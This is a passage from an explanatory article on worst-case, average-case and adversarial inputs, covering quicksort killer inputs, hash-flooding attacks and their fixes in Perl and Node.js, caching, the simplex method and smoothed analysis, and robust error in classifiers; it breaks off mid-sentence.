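# Worst-Case Inputs and Adversarial Examples in Algorithms and Learned Models

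## Worst-case, average-case and adversarial inputs

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that turns an input into an output. For example, it might turn a jumbled list of names into an alphabetical one, or a map and two addresses into a shortest route. The same instructions can finish in a moment on one input and take hours on another of the same length. A worst-case analysis gives the longest running time that any input of a given size can cause. An average-case analysis gives the expected running time when the inputs come from a stated random process. The two can differ greatly, and the difference matters a great deal when someone chooses inputs to cause trouble. Machine-learning researchers have found a similar gap in neural networks, some of which classify almost every ordinary photograph correctly but fail on copies with small, deliberate changes.

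### Cost and how it grows

An algorithm's performance on an input can be measured by its running time, memory use or error. For sorting, the usual measure is the number of comparisons, each of which checks which of two items belongs first. People mostly want to know how these measures grow with the size of the input, which for a list is its number of items, n.

Two rates of growth, n² and n log n, come up often. The logarithm is to base 2, so log n is roughly the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1, which is about 10 for a thousand, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. For a thousand items, n log n is about 10,000 and n² is a million. For a million items, they are about 20 million and a trillion.

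Merge sort halves the list, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results, and its running time grows as n log n. Insertion sort takes the items one by one and puts each in its place among those before it, and its running time grows as n². In *Quicksort*, a set of Princeton lecture slides, Sedgewick and Wayne give running times for a home computer that makes 100 million comparisons a second. Merge sort takes about a second for a million items and 18 minutes for a billion, while insertion sort takes 2.8 hours and 317 years. Constant factors hardly matter beside that difference, since insertion sort would still take more than 150 years to sort a billion items if it ran twice as fast.

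Insertion sort is not always slow, though. On a list that is already in order it needs only about n steps, and there it beats merge sort, as Roughgarden (2020) points out in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*. Almost any two algorithms trade places like this on some inputs, so ranking them takes a rule for boiling down a whole profile of costs to one number. Worst-case cost is the maximum:

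worst-case cost of A at size n = max of cost(A, z), over all allowed inputs z of size n

Average-case cost is an expectation, meaning an average that weights each input by its probability:

average-case cost of A at size n = E[cost(A, z)], with z drawn from a distribution D over inputs of size n

A good worst-case figure holds for every user's data, which is why Roughgarden thinks it suits general-purpose code such as a programming language's default sorting routine. An average-case figure depends on the distribution D, which someone has to supply. Black (2008) warns in *average case*, an entry in a dictionary of algorithms, that it can be difficult to decide what the expected or reasonable cases are. Sometimes there is enough recent data to decide. Often the analyst just picks a convenient distribution to stand in for typical inputs. Typical inputs are those that arise in ordinary use, whether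 or not anyone could write down their true probabilities.

### Quicksort on a thousand items

Tony Hoare invented quicksort in 1959. The program picks one item, the pivot, and compares every other item with it. It puts smaller items in one list and larger ones in another, then sorts each list the same way. The simplest version always takes the first item as the pivot. Assume that all items are distinct and that the two new lists keep their items in the original order.

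In the list 4, 2, 1, 3, 5, the pivot is the first item, 4. Comparing it with the other four items puts 2, 1, 3 on one side and 5 on the other. The pivot of 2, 1, 3 is 2, and two more comparisons put 1 and 3 on either side of it, so the list is sorted after six comparisons. If the same items are already in order, as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the first pivot is 1. Four comparisons show that every other item is larger, so one side is empty and the other holds 2, 3, 4, 5. The next pivot, 2, is again the smallest, and the pattern continues for a total of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 comparisons. Each round removes only one item from the list, whereas a good pivot would split it in half.

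For a thousand items in sorted order, the program makes 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons. No order can require more. Every comparison involves the current pivot, which is then left out of later rounds, so the program never compares the same pair twice, and a thousand items form exactly 499,500 pairs.

When all input orders are equally likely, most pairs of items are never compared. Roughgarden (2020) sketches the standard proof in *Distributional Analysis*. Take the items that will end up in positions i and j of the sorted list, with i < j. They stay in the same sublist until the program picks one of them, or an item between them in value, as the pivot. If it picks one of the two, it compares them. If it picks an item between them, they go into different sublists and are never compared. Each of the j − i + 1 items in that range is equally likely to be picked first, so the chance of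 a comparison is 2/(j − i + 1). The program therefore always compares neighbours in the final order, but it compares the smallest and largest of a thousand items only one time in 500.

Adding these chances over all pairs gives the expected number of comparisons. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2019), in *A Detailed Analysis of Quicksort Running Time*, state it exactly as 2(n + 1)Hₙ − 4n, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For a thousand items, this is about 10,986 comparisons, roughly 1/45 of the worst case. Their variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 640, so the number of comparisons for a sorted list is more than 760 standard deviations above the mean.

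Sorted order is not the only bad one. The University of Washington's *Quicksort Reading* also lists descending order, and an order that alternates between the next-smallest and next-largest values, such as 1, 5, 2, 4, 3. In all of these, every pivot is the smallest or the largest of what remains. That leaves two choices at each step until the last item, so 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the n! possible orders reach the maximum: 16 of the 120 orders of five items, but fewer than one in 10²²⁶⁶ of the orders of a thousand. (Ekhad and Zeilberger give the chance as 1/n!, which leaves out the factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹.)

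So anyone who tests this program on random orders will never see its worst case. In practice, though, people often sort lists that are already sorted. Log entries, for example, arrive in time order. A program may also re-sort yesterday's file after adding one record at the end, and having that record out of place reduces the 499,500 comparisons by fewer than a thousand. Sedgewick and Wayne warn that many textbook versions of quicksort take quadratic time on sorted or reversed arrays, and also on arrays with many duplicates, as when sorting a population by age.

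Suppose one list in ten arrives sorted and the rest arrive in random order. For a thousand items, the program then makes about 60,000 comparisons on average, more than five times the textbook figure, although only D has changed.

### Worst, rare and chosen

"Worst-case", "rare" and "adversarial" describe different properties of an input, though people often use them interchangeably. Whether an input is the worst case depends on the algorithm and on which inputs are allowed, not on its probability. An input is rare if it has low probability under the distribution, and adversarial if someone chose it to make the algorithm perform badly. A sorted list is a worst-case input for quicksort when the first element is the pivot, yet sorted lists are common, and usually nobody chose them to slow the algorithm down. Any particular shuffle of a thousand items has a probability of one in 1,000!, but nearly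 all such shuffles take around 11,000 comparisons to sort this way.

It is a serious mistake to assume that a system is safe because bad inputs are rare. An estimate of how often they occur, based on last month's traffic, is little help once someone who profits from a bad input starts sending it, as people who build attacks on real sorting routines do. An attacker needs to find only one such input and can then send it every time.

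The adversary is theorists' name for whoever or whatever chooses inputs to make an algorithm perform badly. Stanford University's *The Adversary* describes it as a fictitious, omniscient structure that supplies the inputs on which a given algorithm performs worst. In a proof, "the adversary picks the input" means "for every input". Roughgarden argues that, as a model of where data comes from, the adversary amounts to Murphy's Law, with the input depending on the algorithm that has to process it. He finds this "rather paranoid" outside security. His objection seems right if the aim is to predict what data an algorithm will receive. But a guarantee that holds against the adversary also covers bad inputs that arise without malice, such as a sorted log file.

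The adversary moves after the designer has settled on an algorithm, and the order of moves matters because different algorithms have different worst inputs. Suppose that quicksort takes the middle item as its pivot instead of the first (and the left of the two middle items when the count is even). Working through the lists above by hand gives these numbers of comparisons:

| Order of the list | First item as pivot | Middle item as pivot |
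|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 4, 2, 1, 3, 5 | 6 | 10 |

The new rule makes sorted input the best case, but it turns the previously harmless list into a worst case. It is still an improvement for most users, since sorted lists turn up far more often than 4, 2, 1, 3, 5 and longer lists of the same kind. According to the University of Washington notes, a more careful rule, which takes the median of three evenly spaced items, handles ascending and descending lists, but one can still construct a list that makes it take quadratic time. Merge sort avoids this problem because its running time grows as n log n for every input order, so an adversary can't make it quadratic by rearranging the list. Another option is to pick pivots at random, so that nobody can tell in advance which lists will be slow.

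### Error as a cost

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes supervised learning as a process in which a training algorithm receives labelled examples and adjusts a model to minimise a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. Nobody writes down the rule that separates cats from dogs, and the classifier's behaviour on inputs unlike the training examples is a by-product of fitting it to those examples.

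Running time is rarely a concern here, since a standard image network does about the same arithmetic for every picture of a given size. The quantity of interest is error, which is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Developers report the share of test inputs, kept out of training, that the classifier gets wrong. If the test inputs come from a distribution D, this test error estimates the average error under D. Like the 10,986 comparisons above, it is an average-case figure that depends on the input distribution.

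*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) contrasts this ordinary error with robust error, the probability that a mistake exists somewhere within an allowed distance of the input. In the notation used for sorting:

ordinary error = E[ 1 if f(x) ≠ y, else 0 ]

robust error = E[ max over δ in Δ of (1 if f(x + δ) ≠ y, else 0) ]

Here f is the classifier, x is an input and y is its correct label, with x and y drawn from D. The perturbation set Δ contains the changes that the adversary may make to x. Because Δ includes making no change, robust error is at least as high as ordinary error, and the two are equal when Δ contains nothing else. An adversarial example is a changed input x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, such as an image with slightly altered pixels.

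Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 95%. If, for 400 of those 950 images, some change from the set Δ would produce a wrong label, its robust accuracy is 55%, which the ordinary test would not reveal.

The maximum and the average both carry over from sorting, but they combine differently. Worst-case running time is a maximum over every allowed input of a given size. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) writes the machine-learning version as an average over the data of a maximum over perturbations, with a general loss in place of the 0-or-1 error. A maximum over all possible images would be nearly useless, because any classifier that makes a single mistake anywhere would get the worst possible score. Keeping the search close to real data makes the measure informative, but it also requires someone to choose the set of allowed perturbations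 Δ, and the label y has to remain correct under every change in that set. Sorting doesn't need these assumptions, because a list of numbers has a correct order however it was scrambled.

### What the adversary knows

The damage an adversary can do depends on what it knows as well as on which inputs are allowed. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but fixes all the inputs before the algorithm makes its random choices. An adaptive adversary sees earlier outputs before choosing the next input. A white-box adversary also sees the internal state, such as random bits or a model's weights.

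Much of this vocabulary comes from work on streaming algorithms, which process data as it arrives because there is too much to store. According to Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, classical guarantees for these algorithms cover only fixed inputs and often fail when later data depends on earlier outputs. This dependence need not be malicious. For example, a viewer's next click depends on which films a recommendation system has just shown. *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (2022) considers a stronger adversary that sees the algorithm's entire internal state at every step.

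The labels differ slightly in meaning between fields. Woodruff and Zhou use "black-box" for an adversary who sees only outputs. NIST uses it for an attacker who knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it, and "white-box" for one who knows the training data and the model's architecture.

These distinctions matter only when something about the program is hidden from the adversary, such as the random seed that fixes its choices. First-element quicksort has no such hidden information, so anyone who has read the code can work out every output and internal step in advance. The oblivious adversary is therefore as strong as the white-box one, and either can force the worst case with the list 1, 2, 3, …, 1,000.

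## How bad inputs are built for real programs

A bad order for first-item quicksort is easy to find by hand because the pivot rule is simple. Library sorts use more careful rules, so working out a bad list for one on paper is tedious. *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (McIlroy, 1999) presents a short program that makes almost any quicksort take quadratic time, without reading its source code, and produces the list that caused the slowdown.

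### A comparison function that makes up the data

The standard C sorting routine, qsort, can sort items of any type because it compares them only by calling a function that the caller supplies. Normally that function looks up two values and returns which is smaller. McIlroy's function starts with no values and assigns them while the sort is running.

At the start every item is "gas", which means that its value is undecided. The function can "freeze" a gas item into a "solid" one by giving it a fixed value, and it gives out these values in increasing order: 0, 1, 2 and so on. It answers each comparison as follows:

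- If both items are solid, their values decide.
- If one is solid and the other is gas, the solid one is smaller.
- If both are gas, the function freezes one of them and then applies the previous rule.

No answer contradicts an earlier one, because a gas item counts as larger than every solid item, and if it freezes later, it gets a value larger than any already assigned.

Suppose that a quicksort on a thousand items takes item A as its pivot and compares it with B, C, D and the rest. In the first comparison, A and B are both gas, and the function has no information yet about which is the pivot. Suppose it freezes B, which goes to the low side. A is still gas, and the function marks it as the "pivot candidate", the gas item that most recently came through a comparison unfrozen. In the next comparison, A and C are both gas, so the function freezes the candidate, A. C, D and all the others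 are still gas, so they compare as larger than A. The pass has used 999 comparisons to put one item on the low side and 998 on the high side. Those 998 are all still gas and haven't been compared with one another, so the next pass begins the same way on 998 items.

If every pass goes this way, the total is 999 + 997 + … + 1 = 250,000 comparisons, or n²/4, about 23 times the average for a random order. A wrong first guess helps the sort, because the pass then removes two items. When the function freezes the pivot straight away, each pass removes only one item and the total is nearly twice as large.

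McIlroy ran the program against four library sorts:

| Library sort | Pivot rule | Comparisons forced |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Unix 4.0 | Middle item | 0.25n² |
| Irix 6.4 | Median of three | 0.25n² |
| gcc 2.7 (Windows) | Not known | 0.097n² |
| Bentley | Median of medians | 0.088n² |

For a million items, 0.25n² is 250 billion comparisons. A computer that makes 100 million comparisons a second would take about 42 minutes to do them, compared with a quarter of a second for a list in random order.

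Taking the median of three does no better than taking the middle item, because finding the median of three gas items freezes two of them. One becomes the pivot and the other goes to the low side, so the list still shrinks by only two per pass. Jon Bentley's sort, which Bentley and McIlroy had described in 1993, examines more items to choose a pivot. More of them freeze, and the list shrinks by six per pass. That predicts about n²/12, or 0.083n², comparisons, which is close to the measured figure. The better pivot rule therefore cut the number of comparisons to about a third, but the growth is still quadratic.

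The method works only on a sort that picks its pivot with a fixed number of comparisons and then compares the pivot with every other element in one unbroken run. Every quicksort McIlroy had seen did this. The same program is useless against insertion sort, where it forced only n − 1 comparisons, the fewest possible.

When the sort finishes, the values in their original positions form an ordinary list. Sorting that list with the same deterministic routine and a normal comparison function produces the same result at every comparison, so the sort is just as slow. An attacker can therefore build the list on their own machine and reuse it elsewhere.

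### Random pivots and a limit on depth

Picking the pivot at random does not help when McIlroy's comparison function sets the items' values while the sort runs. Whichever of the thousand items the routine picks has no value yet, and the function soon gives it a low one. The running time depends on the pivot's rank, which the function still controls.

When the finished list is replayed, its values are fixed and the new run draws new pivots, each equally likely to be any of the remaining items. The calculation that gave an average of 10,986 comparisons for a thousand items in random order relies only on this fact about the pivots, so the same average applies to McIlroy's list or any other fixed list of a thousand distinct items. A very slow run is still possible, but Musser, in *Introspective Sorting and Selection Algorithms*, describes its probability as extremely low. Most real attackers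 can only replay a list, because people who send data to a server rarely get to supply its comparison function. However, the protection depends on fresh random choices. If the program starts from the same seed every time, an attacker can build a slow list for that seed.

Musser was not satisfied with the speed of random pivots. A single random item makes a worse pivot on average than a median of three, and drawing three random items takes too long. But the median of three also performs badly on some lists, which Musser calls "median-of-three killers". An eight-item example is 1, 5, 3, 7, 2, 4, 6, 8. The routine compares the first item, the last item and the one just right of the centre, which are 1, 8 and 2. Their median is 2, the second-smallest item in the list. Partitioning swaps the 2 with the 5 and leaves 3, 7, 5, 4, 6, 8 on the high side, where the same three positions hold 3, 8 and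 4. The median is again the second-smallest item. In a longer list of this kind, with n items, at least the first n/4 partitions remove only two items each, which is enough to make the running time quadratic.

Musser's solution, introsort, is a median-of-three quicksort that tracks how deeply it has divided the list. Good pivots halve the list each time, so the depth should be about log n. If the depth reaches twice that (32 levels for 100,000 items), introsort stops partitioning and sorts the remaining piece with heapsort, which takes n log n time on any input but is usually slower than quicksort.

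Partitioning and heapsort each take time that grows no faster than n log n, so introsort's total does too. Partitioning takes at most about n comparisons per level, and there are at most 2 log n levels. The pieces that go to heapsort don't overlap, so sorting them all takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than heapsort on the whole list. An attacker can still waste some time with a list that begins like a killer input and continues at random, because introsort then switches to heapsort when quicksort would have recovered. But no list can make introsort quadratic, even if the attacker knows every line of the code, because the guarantee doesn't depend on keeping anything secret.

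### Many keys in one slot

A hash table stores items so that a program can quickly find each one by its key, such as a name or a web address. The table is a row of numbered slots. A hash function turns the key into a large number, and the remainder after dividing that number by the number of slots is the item's slot number. Two keys collide when they get the same slot. Many hash tables keep all the items of one slot in a chain. Before adding a new key, the program compares it with every key in the chain, in case it is already there.

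Take 100,000 keys and 100,000 slots. If the hash function scatters the keys as if at random, a new key meets half another key on average, and adding all of them takes about 50,000 comparisons. If every key lands in one slot, the first meets none, the second meets one and the last meets 99,999. The total is

0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99,999 = 4,999,950,000

which is 100,000 times as many. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, give the probability that this happens by accident as (1/b)ⁿ⁻¹ for n keys and b slots. Here that is one in 10⁴⁹⁹'⁹⁹⁵. An attacker who knows the hash function, though, can compute colliding keys in advance and then needs only a way to get enough of them into the table. Web servers, for example, put the fields of incoming requests into hash tables as a matter of course.

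Crosby and Wallach tried this on real software. For the programming language Perl, they used about an hour of computing time to search for strings that collide under the hash functions of two versions, 5.6.1 and 5.8.0. Version 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds, almost two hours, to insert about 90,000 of the strings made for it. Version 5.8.0 inserted the same strings in less than two seconds, but took 6,838 seconds to insert the strings made for it. As with the pivot rules for quicksort, changing the function changed which inputs were bad but did not eliminate them.

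Their other results were uneven. Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, took 14.57 minutes to load about 143,000 colliding addresses and 10.55 minutes to load random ones, a difference they say is no "smoking gun". Dan Bernstein's domain-name cache was less vulnerable because it stops searching a chain after 100 entries.

Bro, an intrusion detector that watches network traffic for signs of an attack, suffered the worst damage. Its hash function combined the parts of each key with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so collisions were very easy to compute. Bro normally processed about 1,200 packets a second on the test machine, and the attack cut this to 24. The more effective of two attacks made Bro drop 71% of its traffic when sent at 16 kilobits a second, less than a dial-up modem could carry, and 78% at 160 kilobits a second. While Bro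 was dropping traffic, an attacker could send something else past it.

The setting was artificial in some ways. Crosby and Wallach filled the table beforehand, had Bro watch only for port scans, and shortened one of its timeouts from five minutes to 30 seconds. Bro was also easy to overload without collisions, since it could handle a plain flood of packets only up to around 400 kilobits a second. Still, the collisions cut the necessary bandwidth by a factor of about 25, to 16 kilobits a second, which makes the attack much harder to notice.

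### Hiding the hash function

A stronger hash function does not solve the problem if the attacker knows which function the program uses. MD5, then a standard cryptographic function, made it hard to find two keys with the same full 128-bit output, but a hash table uses only the remainder when that output is divided by the table size. On a 450 MHz processor, Crosby and Wallach found about five keys a second that shared a slot in a table of half a million. At that rate, finding 100,000 colliding keys takes under six hours.

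Their proposal was universal hashing, which Carter and Wegman had introduced in 1979. The program has a whole family of hash functions and picks one at random when it starts. The family is built so that, for any two different keys x and y,

probability that h(x) = h(y) is at most ε

where ε is small and the probability is over the random choice of h. This property is enough to keep the expected chains short for any keys fixed in advance, as a short proof shows. In one version, the program multiplies each byte of the key by a secret number, adds up the products and a secret constant, and takes the remainder after division by a large prime.

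Programmers worried that universal hashing would be slow. The fastest universal function that Crosby and Wallach tested processed 12-byte keys from main memory at 33 megabytes a second, compared with 50 for a bare XOR. XOR's lead was much larger when the keys were already in the processor's cache, but hashing is only part of what a program does. In two Perl scripts that did little except use hash tables, switching to universal hashing changed the running time by at most 10% in either direction. Crosby and Wallach concluded that there was "no excuse" for not at least trying it.

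Many programmers still had not guarded against hash collisions eight years later. An advisory carried by Openwall (2011) listed Java, PHP, Python and Ruby among the affected languages and called the flaw practically identical to the one from 2003. While updates were being prepared, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, suggested limiting the processing time and size of requests. Such limits restrict the input size n, so they contain the damage without making collisions rarer.

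The lasting fix in most languages was a seeded hash, in which the program mixes a random secret, the seed, into every hash value. Seeding is easy to get wrong, and Node.js has done so several times. Node.js runs JavaScript on servers using V8, the engine from Google's Chrome browser. According to V8's *About that hash flooding vulnerability in Node.js…*, its engineers added a random seed soon after the 2011 disclosure. V8 could also start faster by loading a snapshot, a saved copy of its memory with hash tables already filled in. The snapshot included the seed, so every server running a given release had the same one. The developers knew this and turned snapshots off, but a few years later others confused the hash seed with a different random value and turned them back on. Nobody noticed until May 2017. The eventual fix picks a new seed after loading the snapshot and rearranges the tables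 to match.

A mistake like this is hard to spot because a program with a fixed seed gives correct answers at full speed on all ordinary data. NCC Group's *Technical Advisory* also lists five actively maintained libraries for QUIC, a protocol for internet connections, where the security firm has found the flaw since late 2024.

### Node.js in 2025 and 2026

Version 24 of Node.js came with a V8 release that had switched to a faster hash function called rapidhash. Node.js' *Tuesday, July 15, 2025 Security Releases* (2025) reports that an attacker could then produce many collisions without knowing the seed (CVE-2025-27209). In *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8*, Joyee Cheung, who wrote the fix for the next such flaw, explains that rapidhash relies on a set of internal constants. A gap in the configuration had left them hardcoded, so they were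 the same for everyone. Cheung adds that Node.js first went back to a seeded hash, and that later versions generate the constants at random when the program starts.

The V8 team did not class this as a security vulnerability. In a browser, the worst outcome is one frozen tab, which the user can close. A Node.js server handles many users' requests in a single loop, so one request that blocks the loop holds up everyone, and the same worst case becomes a serious vulnerability. The severity depends on who supplies the inputs and who has to wait.

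The second flaw, CVE-2026-21717, was older and simpler. V8 hashes strings that look like whole numbers, such as "1234", differently from other text. For numbers that fit in 24 bits (below about 16.8 million), the hash was essentially the number itself, with no seed. In a table with 32,768 slots, "1234" went to slot 1234, and so did "34002", because 34,002 is 32,768 + 1,234. Anyone could find more such numbers by adding 32,768 again. V8's table keeps one string per slot and looks for a free slot after a collision, so many strings with the same starting slot slow the table down, just as a long chain does.

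According to Node.js' *Tuesday, March 24, 2026 Security Releases* (2026), the flaw is most commonly exposed in services that read JSON, the usual text format for exchanging data on the web, from strangers. Cheung reports that about 2 megabytes of JSON could stall a powerful MacBook for about half a minute. Not every server was open to this, because Express, a popular framework for Node.js, refuses requests over 100 kilobytes by default. OSV's *CVE-2026-21717* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity, 5.9 out of 10, and the attack as highly complex.

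### A secret mixing step that V8 can undo

V8 stores the number in the hash so that when a program converts "42" to the number 42, it can read the answer from there instead of parsing the text. Hashing these strings like any others, with a normal seeded hash, would have fixed the problem but destroyed that information. Cheung needed a function that scrambles 24-bit numbers in a way outsiders can't predict but that V8 can quickly reverse using a secret.

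Two simple ways of adding a secret to the hash function fail even if the attacker doesn't know the secret. The first combines the number with a secret by XOR. In a table of 32,768 slots, the last 15 bits of a number determine its slot, and 1,234 and 34,002 have the same last 15 bits. XOR with any secret changes those bits in the same way in both numbers, so the two still collide. The second multiplies the number by one secret and adds another. The two results then differ by a multiple of 32,768, so they also land in the same slot.

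The function that V8 adopted alternates two steps, each of which makes up for a weakness in the other:

x ← x XOR ⌊x / 2¹²⌋

x ← m · x mod 2²⁴

Each round has two steps. The first folds the upper 12 bits into the lower 12 with XOR. The second multiplies the result by a secret odd number m modulo 2²⁴, and the carries spread changes to higher bits. V8 generates a separate multiplier for each round at start-up and does one more fold after the last round. It can undo both steps. Repeating the fold restores the original bits, because the upper half hasn't changed and the two XORs cancel. Multiplying by the inverse of m modulo 2²⁴, which exists for every odd m, reverses the multiplication.

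Cheung measured how well this mixes by flipping one bit of the input and counting how often each bit of the output changes. Ideally, each changes half the time. On the scale used, 0 is ideal and 1,000 means no mixing:

| Function | Bias |
|---|---|
| XOR with a secret | 1,000 |
| Multiply and add | 797.5 |
| One round | 446.9 |
| Two rounds | 3.4 |

The figures that made two rounds look good enough came from a single default set of multipliers. With 50 randomly generated sets, the bias for two rounds averaged 7.92 and ranged from 2.03 to 40.37, so some servers would have drawn a noticeably weaker function than others. With three rounds it averaged 0.50 and ranged from 0.37 to 1.68, so even the worst three-round result was better than the best two-round one. V8 uses three rounds, and its scores on four standard JavaScript benchmarks changed by 0.2% or less.

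The bias is an average over inputs and bit positions, though, so it can miss the specific inputs an attacker would choose. Multiply-and-add scores better than XOR even though both leave the collisions above in place. Cheung calls the measurement a smoke test, necessary but not sufficient, and argues for the fix mainly from what the attacker can't see.

The assumed attacker is remote and never sees a hash value or the multipliers, and network delays hide small differences in timing. The table also holds entries the attacker didn't choose, and the server limits the size and rate of requests. Cheung does not claim protection outside these conditions. Docs.rs' *rapidhash 4.2.2*, the documentation for a version of the hash that V8 uses for ordinary strings, similarly states that someone who can observe hash outputs or response times over a large number of inputs may be able to learn the seed.

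In *HashWick V8 Vulnerability*, Indutny recovered the seed of an earlier version of V8 by measuring response times. The attack took a couple of minutes and about 2 gigabytes of requests, and it repeated each lookup until the microsecond delays added up to a measurable amount.

The secret must also be too long to guess. Expat, a widely used program for reading XML files, already had a random secret in its hash tables, but it was only 4 to 8 bytes long, depending on the machine. The short length was itself a vulnerability, CVE-2026-41080. Pipping reports in *Expat 2.8.0 released, includes security fixes* that the new version uses 16 bytes.

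## Why typical inputs are easier than the worst case

Crosby and Wallach needed about an hour of computing time to find strings that severely slowed Perl's hash tables. Ordinary data almost never does this by accident, partly because of luck, but also because it has structure. For example, programs return to files they have just used, and measurements contain small errors. Theorists have used several such regularities to prove theorems about why an algorithm with a terrible worst case works well in practice.

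### Which page to evict

Roughgarden writes that worst-case analysis not only provides guarantees but is often easier to carry out than average-case analysis, and that the search for better worst-case bounds has led to thousands of new algorithms. However, it predicts an algorithm's performance accurately only when the algorithm performs about equally well on all inputs of the same size. Otherwise, it can be much too pessimistic and can rank algorithms incorrectly, and both problems occur in caching.

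A computer keeps copies of some blocks of data, called pages, in a small, fast memory called the cache. When a program requests a page that isn't there, the system has to fetch it from slow memory. This is called a fault. If the cache is full, the system must also evict a page. The textbook rule is to evict the least recently used page (LRU). Another rule, first in, first out (FIFO), evicts the page that arrived earliest.

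Suppose a cache holds k pages and an adversary requests pages from a set of k + 1. One page is always missing from the cache, and the adversary always requests that one. Every request is then a fault under any deterministic eviction rule, so LRU, FIFO and even a very poor rule all have a worst-case fault rate of 100%. A system that knew all future requests could evict the page whose next request is furthest away. After each fault, it would serve at least k − 1 requests without another, so its fault rate on the same sequence would be at most 1/k.

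Real requests show locality of reference, meaning that a program that has just used a page will probably use it again soon. Susanne Albers, Lene Favrholdt and Oliver Giel built this into a theorem in 2005. Let f(n) be the largest number of different pages that can appear in any n consecutive requests. If f(n) = n, there is no restriction. If f(n) is √n rounded up, 9 requests in a row involve at most 3 different pages, and 100 involve at most 10. Provided that f levels off in a regular way, the lowest fault rate that any deterministic rule can guarantee is

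α = (k − 1) / (f⁻¹(k + 1) − 2)

where f⁻¹(k + 1) is the length of the shortest run of requests that can contain k + 1 different pages. LRU achieves this rate for every such f and every cache of two or more pages. FIFO does worse for many of them.

With a cache of three pages and the square-root function, four different pages can appear only in a run of 10 or more requests, so α = 2/8, or 25%. An adversary can force this rate by requesting the page missing from the cache three times, then requesting whichever page is now missing five times, and repeating the pattern. Only the first request in each group is a fault, so there are two faults in every eight requests.

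LRU does no worse in the long run, because it evicts a page only after the program has requested three others since that page's last use. Suppose a stretch of requests begins with a fault, contains one more and ends just before the third. If we extend it to include the request before it and the fault after it, it contains requests for at least four different pages. This is immediate if the three faults and the earlier request are all for different pages. If two of them are for the same page, LRU must have evicted that page in between, so the program requested three others. The extended stretch is therefore at least 10 requests long, and the original at least eight. The argument fails for FIFO, which may evict a page the program has just used because that page was loaded long ago.

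For a cache of k = 10,000 pages, the formula gives 1/(k + 1), or about 0.01%. (Roughgarden's text gives 1/√k, or 1%, which doesn't follow from the formula.) This is still a worst-case guarantee, but it covers a smaller set of inputs, and a hostile program that shares the cache can produce inputs outside that set.

### The long way round a cube

Linear programming means making a weighted sum as large as possible while keeping other weighted sums within limits. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make when steel and labour are limited. The allowed choices form a solid with flat faces, and if there is a best choice, at least one is at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method, from the 1940s, starts at a corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. A pivot rule (unrelated to quicksort's pivots) determines which edge to follow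 when several lead to an improvement.

The method routinely solves programs with millions of variables and constraints. In 1972, however, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed programs on which the number of steps is exponential. A common version of their example, with three variables, is

maximise 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃

subject to x₁ ≤ 5, 4x₁ + x₂ ≤ 25, 8x₁ + 4x₂ + x₃ ≤ 125, and no variable below zero

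The allowed region is a distorted cube with eight corners. Dantzig's rule raises whichever variable brings the largest gain per unit, counting the unused part of each limit as a variable too. From the corner where all three are zero, it takes this route:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Value of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
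| 4 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 65 | 95 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 85 | 105 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 125 | 125 |

It visits every corner. The same pattern with n variables has 2ⁿ corners, so visiting them all takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. For 50 variables, that is about 10¹⁵ steps, or 36 years at a million steps a second.

The last corner in the table is next to the first, so raising x₃ alone would have reached it in one step. A rule that picks the step with the largest total gain does this. But, as Roughgarden notes, contrived programs force exponential time under all the common pivot rules.

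The ellipsoid method was the first algorithm for linear programs with a polynomial worst-case bound, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Choosing by worst-case running time alone would have meant replacing the simplex method with the ellipsoid method, even though the ellipsoid method is not competitive in practice. Five years later, researchers developed interior-point methods, which are both polynomial in the worst case and fast in practice.

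### A small error in every number

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed an explanation for the simplex method's speed in 2001. In their model, an adversary chooses any input, and chance then changes every number in it a little. The cost that matters is the expected cost after the change, for the adversary's best choice:

smoothed cost of A = max over inputs z of E[cost(A, z + σg)]

Here g is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the errors. The model limits the numbers in z to a size of about 1, so that σ works as a relative error. When σ = 0, the smoothed complexity equals the worst-case complexity. As σ grows, the noise outweighs the adversary's choice, and the smoothed complexity approaches an average over random inputs.

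Such errors destroy the arrangement that makes the simplex method take a long route on the Klee–Minty cube. With 50 variables, the weights in the cube's last constraint range from 1 to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. After scaling, errors of one part in a million are far larger than the smallest weights.

A proof has to cover every other linear program too. Spielman and Teng analysed a pivot rule that projects the solid onto a plane and follows the outline of its shadow, so it takes at most as many steps as the outline has corners. The turns at these corners add up to 360 degrees, so an outline with very many corners must have many that are nearly straight, and random errors make nearly straight corners unlikely.

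Their bound for a program with d variables and n constraints was of the order of σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶. That is polynomial, which was the point, but far too large to predict anything. Others reduced it over the next two decades. Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts, in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025), proved that one version of the method needs at most, up to a constant factor,

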